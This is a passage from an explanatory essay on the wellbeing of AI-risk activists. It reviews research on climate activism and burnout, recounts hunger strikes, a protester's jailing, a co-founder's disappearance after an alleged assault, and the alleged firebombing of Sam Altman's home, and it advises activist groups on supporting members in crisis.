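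Legislators who speak publicly about extinction could have the opposite effect. Owen may never meet any of the hundred or so parliamentarians who backed ControlAI's campaign, but he could show his sister the list, and she might find it harder to believe that only odd people worry about this. He could also show her a poll, as long as he didn't exaggerate the result. If he told his friends that most people expect AI to kill everyone, they would think of the people they know and decide he was wrong.

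For his own sake, Owen could follow Greenberg's advice and tell one friend how he feels instead of arguing, then ask whether AI ever worries them too. The friend might say yes but be worried about their job, or about a daughter who confides in a chatbot. That worry would be different from Owen's, but he would know more about his friend than he learned from the laugh.

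## Does activism protect people or exhaust them?

Owen could have that conversation and join his local chapter in the same week. The Phoenix volunteer found that campaigning made the fear more bearable, but no study seems to have followed AI campaigners to see whether they end up calmer or more tired. The closest research is on climate activists, who also fear a huge threat they can't stop alone.

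Climate activism may be easier on people than AI activism in some ways. A climate campaign can partly succeed, since every fraction of a degree of avoided warming helps, whereas many people worried about AI picture a single catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. Climate groups are also easier to find, and their members rarely have to explain what climate change is before saying it frightens them. If activism helps people by giving them company or small victories, an AI group may help them less.

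### One positive result out of eight

*Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 284 American university students aged 18 to 35 online in late 2020. The students rated how often worry about the climate cost them sleep, made them cry or got in the way of their work. They also reported how often, before the pandemic, they had done things like join a protest or organise a petition, and filled in standard questionnaires about depression and anxiety.

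Among students who did little activism, each extra point on a five-point scale of sleeplessness, crying and brooding about the climate was associated with about 3.3 more points on a 24-point depression scale. Among more active students, the increase was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Activism therefore seemed to weaken the link between climate distress and depression, while private habits such as recycling did not. "More active" here means a score of only about 2 on an activism scale from 0 (never) to 4 (frequently).

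This result is weak evidence. The researchers ran eight tests of whether some kind of action softened the effect of climate anxiety, and only this one was statistically significant. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time, though these tests overlapped, so the exact figure would differ. None of the four tests for general anxiety showed an effect, although the Phoenix volunteer says action cures anxiety.

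Schwartz and colleagues found no significant link between activism and depression overall, and the more active students were more anxious about the climate. Public Health Post's *Do More, Worry Less* wrongly reported that the activists had fewer symptoms of depression.

Sarah Lowe, one of the researchers, thinks collective action helps because students can talk through their feelings with like-minded people and feel less isolated (Medical Xpress, *Collective action helps young adults deal with climate change anxiety*, 2022). That is plausible, but the survey didn't measure how much company or support the students had.

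Later studies have conflicting results. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, the more engaged activists had more confidence that they and others could make a difference, but worse mental health, which the researchers hadn't expected. *Scoping review*, which gathers research on climate anxiety in children and young adults, found three studies in which hope or a sense of agency was linked to more anxiety, and two in which pessimism or low confidence was.

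### A year with young British activists

In the most informative study, *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (November 2026), Thompson, Curtin and colleagues surveyed 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35 and tried to reach them again after six and twelve months. At the start, 151 described themselves as environmental activists or volunteers, and the other 90 came from the general population.

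The table shows how the activists and volunteers differed from other participants who started with the same score. The scales have different lengths, so the numbers are comparable across a row but not down a column.

| Measure | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 5.6 higher | 2.2 higher |
| General psychological distress | 3.7 lower | No clear difference |
| Social connectedness | 6.4 higher | No clear difference |
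| Hope about the climate | 11.1 higher | No clear difference |
| Distress about the climate | 5.4 higher | No clear difference |
| Disruption of daily life by climate worries | No clear difference | 5.5 lower |

After six months, the active group felt better and more connected in general but worse about the climate. One participant said activism had made the subject "way less isolating", because nobody in the group had to argue that it mattered. Others described ridicule, setbacks and learning more about the problem than they had wanted to know. By the end of the year, the group's distress about the climate had fallen again, and it was disturbing their sleep, work and relationships less than at the start.

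Thompson and colleagues emphasise that the gain in wellbeing lasted. But for a lonely person, the third row matters more. After a year, the active group was no better connected than anyone else. With only 119 people in that comparison, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Or making friends in a movement may help most in the first few months.

Friendship didn't reduce the worry, either. Participants who became more connected tended to have slightly more climate distress later, perhaps because their new friends kept talking about the climate. Greater connectedness explained only about 13 percent of the gain in wellbeing.

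There are reasons to doubt the size of these effects. The six-month gain in wellbeing is a fifth of the scale's range, which is a lot for people who were already active when the study began. The first survey was in January and the second in summer, and the season may have affected the two groups differently. Thompson and colleagues point out that it was the hottest year on record and that British activists were facing long prison sentences, which could explain why they felt worse about the climate. Nearly half the participants dropped out. The researchers adjusted for this using participants' initial answers, but that can't fully correct for people who left because they burned out during the study.

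### Who joins and who leaves

A more basic problem with studies that survey people only once is that someone with severe depression may not have the energy to get to a meeting, so activists could be healthier than other people even if activism does nothing for them. Schwartz and colleagues saw hints of this in what students wrote. Forty-seven students had high climate anxiety and probable depression or an anxiety disorder. Those in this group who described their climate actions gave less detail about collective action than the other students did. One wished there were a group where they could talk to people about climate change, but found it very hard to meet anyone during the pandemic.

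Fear can also push people into activism. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that people in Britain who were more concerned or anxious about the climate were more likely to be activists. If people join because they are frightened, activism will look harmful in a survey even if it helps them. Surveys of current activists can also make activism look less harmful than it is, because they miss anyone who quit from exhaustion.

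A better study would start questioning people before they join and continue after they leave. This would show whether distress falls after someone becomes active, but, as with the CBT Lab, that person might have felt better anyway. PauseAI could test this by drawing lots to decide who starts now and who starts in three months, since it already has more applicants than it can readily absorb. If those who started first were less lonely or anxious by then than those still waiting, joining would be the likely reason. Anyone who urgently needs company should not have to wait.

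The nearest thing to such a trial is a set of experiments by Laelia Benoit and others, cited by Thompson and colleagues, that tested videos about climate change. Videos that gave viewers nothing to do lowered hope and raised anxiety, while those that pointed to action protected them. This supports PauseAI's habit of ending a film night with a request to write to a politician, but we can learn little from it about what happens to someone who organises the film nights for three years.

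### What burned-out activists say

Research on burnout studies people who have already struggled. Driscoll (2020) distinguishes dropping out, which may be a choice, from burnout, in which accumulated stress becomes so debilitating that committed activists have to cut back or stop. Driscoll also notes that activists with weak ties to other members are more likely to leave, so loneliness can lead people to leave a movement as well as to join one.

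The psychologists Christina Maslach and Mary Gomes argued in 2006 that activism carries a particular emotional burden because activists have to stay aware of enormous problems that the rest of society would rather not face. They were writing about campaigners for peace and other causes, but their argument also applies to Owen, who can't forget what he read in August and whose friends would rather talk about football.

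Paul Gorski is an activist who studies burnout. His 2015 paper with Chen, *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, draws on interviews with 22 American activists from a wide variety of movements. According to FindLaw, the activists described the usual signs of burnout, and many equated being a good activist with making sacrifices. They were afraid others would judge them for taking a holiday.

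Gorski and Chen heard much the same from people campaigning for social justice in education. They felt guilty about resting or even mentioning burnout, and The Society Pages attributes this guilt to a "culture of martyrdom". Activists of colour also faced racism within the movement, which hastened their burnout.

In a later study, Gorski and two colleagues interviewed 17 American animal rights activists and sorted the causes of burnout into three groups: the activists' own motives and psychology, the culture of their organisations, and the way members fought with and marginalised one another. Apparently, even activists who could cope with the suffering of animals could be worn out by their colleagues.

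In *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism*, Nah reports that some human rights leaders hid their fears because they thought showing them would demoralise the movement. Most activists coped in private, and few organisations had practices for looking after people. But the activists also said the work gave them a sense of wellbeing, so they weren't simply choosing between their health and useful work.

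The interviews can't show how common burnout is, because they focus on people who know it well. The samples are small, and one researcher, Gorski, worked on three of the four studies. Still, activists in quite different movements had similar complaints, and several were about habits a group could change. Telling members that they can take August off, for example, is much easier than winning a treaty.

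### The same pressures in AI groups

AI groups have most of these pressures, and short timelines probably make some of them worse. Gorski told VICE that activists burn out when they feel a sense of urgency but things change slowly. In November 2025 Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI told reporters that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, according to KQED. Few international treaties are completed that quickly. A person who believes in such a deadline will find it hard to see a year of meetings with politicians' staff as progress, even if the meetings are going well.

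Volunteers also have no obvious point at which to stop, because if everyone's life depends on the campaign, another hour of leafleting always seems worth more than an hour of television. Holly Elmore estimates that her strategy needs at least three years. A volunteer organiser who gives PauseAI US ten hours a week for that long will have put in more than 1,500 hours, which is most of a year's full-time work, on top of an ordinary job.

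Some people give up much more. KQED reported that Stop AI consisted mostly of a small group who had once lived together in a house in West Oakland. Guido Reichstadter, one of its founders, had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and said he was away from them because he wanted to guarantee them a future. Living with fellow campaigners provides company, but makes it harder to take a break from the cause.

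### Hunger strikes in San Francisco and London

On September 1, 2025, Reichstadter, then 45, stopped eating and sat down outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing AI, and he wanted its chief executive to meet him. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him.

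Trazzi fainted within about a week and stopped his fast on the advice of two doctors. He thanked his supporters and said the movement would continue, with the other two still on strike. Nearly two weeks into his own fast, Reichstadter spoke with Sheremet by video. They compared tactics and consoled each other, and Sheremet told him to "keep it up."

The call shows how activism can give people close company but also put them in danger. Each man had found someone who took the threat as seriously as he did, which many lonely people in this field want. But their friendship rested partly on a shared fast, so encouraging the other man to continue meant encouraging him to take a growing medical risk. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had become concerned about AI only three months earlier after meeting Reichstadter and others, said she might start a hunger strike too.

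An indefinite hunger strike also has nearly all the risk factors for burnout identified in the research. It has no agreed end, and the person fasting doesn't control the outcome. Anthropic had not publicly responded by the time of the call. Trazzi's decision to stop was probably the healthiest part of the story, because he listened to people outside the protest and could stop without disowning the cause.

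### Seven days in jail

Kaufmyn took a different risk when she and other members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters on Saturday, February 22, 2025, and sat down in front of them. The offices were closed. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the police offered to let the protesters continue on the pavement a few feet away, but the protesters refused to move.

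In June 2026 a jury found Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, guilty of four misdemeanours, though the judge dismissed one on free speech grounds, according to her lawyer in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She entered jail on August 14, aged 69. She is apparently the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

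She told Gazetteer SF that the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans", but she planned to keep organising, even from jail. In a jail interview for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she talked about surveillance and lost jobs as well as extinction.

Nothing she said suggests that she was burned out, but she is an unusual case. She was retired, so she had no job to lose, and she had been a labour organiser during her 40 years at City College of San Francisco. A 25-year-old with a first job and no experience of losing campaigns might be affected very differently by the same week in jail. The jail term had a fixed end, but by then she had been facing the case for about a year and a half.

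Supporters called the jailed protester the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI*. Praise like this may help someone face jail, but newer members also learn from it what their group admires. Someone who writes two letters a month and spends evenings at home may conclude that they aren't really trying, which is how the activists in Gorski's interviews came to feel guilty about resting.

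### How much Owen should take on

No study gives a safe number of hours of activism. The best-supported reason to join is company, since the British activists felt more connected after six months and people with weak ties tend to leave. Owen should therefore choose a chapter that meets in person over a list of online tasks, and go to the pub after meetings. He should also keep playing football on Thursdays, because the gain in connectedness may not last, and if he gives up his old friends for the campaign he will have nobody to see when he needs a break from it.

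The case for small tasks with a clear end rests more on inference. In the British study, volunteers gained wellbeing and connection much as activists did, but only the activists became more distressed about the climate in the first six months. Volunteers worked on particular places, while activists tried to change laws and policies. AI risk has no local site, such as a polluted stream, for Owen to clean up. The nearest equivalents are tasks such as welcoming newcomers, running one film night or helping a nervous member write to an MP, where he can see by the end of the evening that he has done some good.

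Suppose the chapter asks him to become its organiser in his second month. He could instead offer to write one letter to a newspaper and come to the monthly meeting until Easter, then reconsider. This would give him time to find out how campaigning affects him before anyone depends on him. If he agrees to organise later, he should ask for a second organiser from the start, so that the group can carry on when he is ill or on holiday.

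He may feel worse about AI at first, because he will hear about it more often. That alone wouldn't be a reason to quit. Lost sleep, trouble at work or rows with his sister would be better reasons to cut back, especially if they lasted several weeks. He could ask her now to tell him if she notices any of these, since his fellow volunteers may be just as tired and think it is normal.

Someone who already works on AI risk all day might do better to skip leafleting and spend the evening with friends who want to talk about something else.

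Nothing in this research supports hunger strikes or blockades as a way to feel better. Someone considering one for political reasons should first talk to a doctor or a lawyer, and to a friend outside the group. They should also agree in advance on what would make them stop.

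## When a member reaches a crisis

Agreeing in advance on what would make a person stop only helps if that person can still keep to the agreement. Since late 2025, two men frightened by AI have apparently become unable to. One had co-founded an advocacy group, and the other had occasionally posted on a different group's chat server. Many of the claims about both men are allegations.

### Sam Kirchner

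Sam Kirchner, who was 27, co-founded Stop AI and often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. He had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and his friends believed him, though they also found him hot-headed and could see the strain he was under. Wynd Kaufmyn, who was later jailed for blockading OpenAI, said he "had the weight of the world on his shoulders". A Stop AI press release in 2024 had quoted him as saying he would find life "not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. The remark was presented as an argument against AI, but a friend who heard it in conversation would have had reason to ask how he was.

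Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who had considered joining the hunger strikes, sometimes talked to Kirchner about toning things down and taking a breath. She sympathised because something similar had happened to her. As a young woman she had protested against nuclear proliferation, met with indifference, and sunk into a deep depression, though decades later she was protesting again. "It's very stressful to contemplate the end of our species", she said.

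In October 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a less gloomy message. Hall thinks this made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". At a planning meeting on November 16, the two sides argued over the wording for a demonstration, and Kirchner walked out. According to Hall, Kirchner came to him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he was worried about what Kirchner would buy, and Kirchner punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn didn't see the assault but went with Hall to the hospital.

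Hall says that the next morning Kirchner was sorry but exasperated by the movement's slow progress, and no longer believed in nonviolence. Members called the police, but say nothing came of it. Stop AI expelled Kirchner but stayed in touch with him until Thursday evening, and its members didn't think he posed an immediate threat. Then he missed a court hearing about an earlier blockade. On Friday his colleagues found his home unlocked and empty, with his laptop and phone still there. They called the police again, warned the big AI companies, and said publicly that he might be a danger "to himself or others".

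OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors that day. Callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to kill people at its offices, Goldman reports, although a senior member of OpenAI's security team saw no sign of an active threat. City Journal says Kirchner had wanted the money for a weapon, but Stop AI's statement said only that his behaviour made Hall, who had just been punched, fear that he might get one.

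No attack followed. Friends searched for Kirchner every day for at least the first two weeks. He was still missing in April 2026, and an Israeli news report from July, *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), also treated him as missing.

### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Early on April 10, 2026, someone set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction", according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

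Prosecutors say he travelled to California to kill Altman. He faces federal charges and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He pleaded not guilty in May, and a judge kept him in custody as a danger to the public but accepted that he might be seriously ill, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

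His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. His parents said he had recently developed mental health problems and had never harmed anyone. Prosecutors say he had planned the attack for weeks. Both accounts could be true, because people can plan while psychotic.

The court heard on July 8 that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Ward said the defence wasn't pursuing this for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

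Moreno-Gama was not simply an isolated man. Ward told the court that he had gone to community college, worked at a pizzeria, started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had plenty of support from his church. His mother moved to be near him during the case. A defence lawyer asking for bail has reason to stress such ties, but Courthouse News reports that the prosecutor didn't dispute them and argued that they had failed to stop him. Even with family and a church, he may have been alone with this particular fear, as Owen is.

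In June, police were also trying to identify a young woman who they thought might have helped him, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

### What each group noticed

Moreno-Gama had been on PauseAI's public Discord server for about two years and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. In December 2025 he posted that it was "time to actually act", which on a campaign group's server could just as easily refer to a petition. He had no role in PauseAI and had never attended an event.

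He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone gave him a firm yes, and he never posted there again. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he had discussed violence against technology executives with the hosts of a podcast about AI.

Three groups of people had each seen something, and together these signs would have been much more worrying than any one alone. But PauseAI's moderators had no obvious way of knowing what he had asked on Stop AI's forum.

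Stop AI gave the right answer to his question, but the answer also ended the conversation. A moderator could then have sent him a private message asking why he wanted to know. He might have lied or not replied, but the message would have taken only a minute to send.

PauseAI US already had stricter rules for its volunteers. They sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, and organisers turn away placards with imagery such as blood. Holly Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama never got far enough in the joining process to have an official role. Rules like these do little for someone who only reads a public server and may never speak to an organiser.

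After the attack, PauseAI condemned it and banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI promised to keep moderating its server and keep its standards clear. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said it would "double down" on peaceful, lawful advocacy.

Stop AI changed more, mostly because of Kirchner. Hall wanted the group to tell people that a better future was still possible "rather than just trying to scare people". By April 2026 five people shared the leadership. Stop AI said it had removed Kirchner and its other founder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025 after they made provocative statements about violence, though UnHerd reports that Reichstadter left amid internal disputes.

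Neither group's public response mentioned new support for distressed members or training for its forum moderators. PauseAI had once run a video group for members struggling with the possibility of extinction, which it could have revived.

### The argument over talk of extinction

Critics say that people who keep warning that the world will end should expect somebody to act on those warnings. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had long accused well-funded groups of spreading fear, argued this about Kirchner in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. After the attack on Altman's home, she told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence.

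City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argues that Stop AI gave a disaffected young man a moral reason to do harm. At one of the group's "Stop AI or We're All Going to Die" protests, a performer dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. Kirchner said on a podcast that members didn't care about their criminal records because they would all be dead soon. But the magazine also credits Stop AI with alerting the police.

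The Center for AI Safety parted ways with the campaigner John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. According to Transformer, Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down the companies' work.

If millions of people hear that everyone may soon die, a few will predictably do something desperate, though nobody can predict which few. That is a reason for people who sincerely believe the warning to choose their words carefully, but not a good enough reason to keep quiet. Saying that a company is taking a reckless gamble gives listeners something to campaign against. By contrast, Kirchner said OpenAI's executives should face charges for the "attempted murder of eight billion people", which makes attacking them sound like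 self-defence.

Even a person who accepts the whole argument about extinction has no good case for violence. Transformer compares the reasoning of a radicalised young man to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which pulling a lever is certain to kill one person and save several. But killing one executive would not stop the executive's company, let alone its rivals, and campaigners would lose much of the public support that a treaty depends on.

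Advocacy groups reply that they give frightened people something lawful to do. PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

If the charges against Moreno-Gama are true, he partly fits this account, since he had spent time around two groups without really joining either. Kirchner fits it badly, because he had colleagues, a cause and plenty to do. By Hall's account, he gave up on nonviolence because this was achieving too little. But his colleagues also refused him the money and raised the alarm, and if he had been acting alone, nobody would have been there to do so.

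### Would a broader movement help?

Transformer blames the small size of the movement more than its message. In its view, the AI safety community issued its warnings before it had built a coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. It points out that decades of climate activism, including warnings about human survival, haven't led to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because few climate campaigners have told their followers that everyone could be dead within three years.

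A broader movement might also bring in more angry people. AI safety groups condemned the attack on Altman's home, and much of the praise for it came from outside those groups. Some social media users called Moreno-Gama a hero or offered to help pay his bail. People who are furious about jobs and billionaires may be less afraid of extinction than current members are, but no more patient. A larger group would need more trained organisers to get to know its new members, and PauseAI was already receiving volunteers faster than it could absorb them.

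Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that it isn't unusual for a movement like this to produce a radical fringe, and that the fringe can make moderates more credible. That may be true of movements in general, but it would be appalling for a moderate group to count on that effect.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against treating groups that want regulation like violent ones. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of these groups, and that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. People at OpenAI have disagreed about how to answer critics. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected to lumping all critics together, though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in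 full. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified and asked for calmer language.

### What is known about people who attack alone

Two cases can't show how often people who fear AI become violent, or whether either man would have been better off in a calmer group. Only one involved an attack on an AI company or its staff, and the defence in that case blames psychosis.

Research on other causes offers some help. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had planned or carried out terrorist acts largely by themselves. Many, but not all, were socially isolated, and no single profile fitted them. They regularly dealt with a wider movement or pressure group, so contact with other believers did not always prevent violence. Their attacks were rarely impulsive. Most usefully for an advocacy group, other people usually knew about the grievance beforehand,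 and in nearly two-thirds of cases the attacker had told friends or family that they intended to act.

About a third of the 119 lone attackers had a history of mental illness. Emily Corner and Gill later compared them with terrorists who belonged to groups, and found that the odds of mental illness were more than 13 times as high among those who acted alone. This doesn't show that isolation made them ill, because terrorist groups may turn away recruits who seem unstable, leaving them to act alone. About two-thirds of the lone attackers had no known history of mental illness, so a community that watched only for illness would miss most of them.

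Everyone in these studies had turned to terrorism, so the studies can't show how likely a lonely, frightened or mentally ill person is to do so. The likelihood is certainly tiny. Suppose one person in 2,000 on a chat server would ever become violent, and moderators had a checklist that always flagged that person and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the others. They would flag about 100 harmless people along with the dangerous one, and no real checklist is nearly that good. Writing to everyone flagged to ask how they were would do much less damage than banning them all, which would cut off about 100 people who were probably just having a bad time.

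### Keeping in touch after an expulsion

Stop AI had little choice but to expel Kirchner. If Hall's account is right, nobody could reasonably have asked Hall to keep attending meetings with him. But Kirchner had built much of his life around the group, and expulsion took away his role and probably much of his social contact in the same week.

In its public statement, the group told Kirchner that its members cared about him, asked him to let them know he was okay, and said that as far as they knew he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". Someone in the wider AI safety community objected that his time working on AI had to be over. Both could be right, since a group can permanently bar someone from campaigning while his friends stay in regular contact with him.

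Suppose a volunteer in Owen's chapter stops sleeping, misses work, and says that letters are pointless and somebody needs to do something drastic. Owen should ask what he means, and whether he is thinking of hurting himself or anyone else. If anyone is in immediate danger, Owen should call emergency services. If the volunteer is in despair but safe for the moment, he can call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain, or call or text 988 in the United States.

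If there is no emergency, the chapter could take the man off its rota and remove his access to its bank account. Someone he trusts could keep seeing him, preferably to talk about something other than AI. That person should know how to reach his family and should not be anyone he has threatened. A dozen volunteers who meet once a month can notice when someone stops turning up, though they can't treat psychosis. Deciding who does what before anyone is in trouble would also help.

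People can know someone well and be in regular contact with him without realizing what he is about to do. Someone who had advised Stop AI and had often disagreed with Kirchner later felt responsible for not seeing that he might go so far. The members who found his home empty on Friday morning had been in touch with him the evening before.
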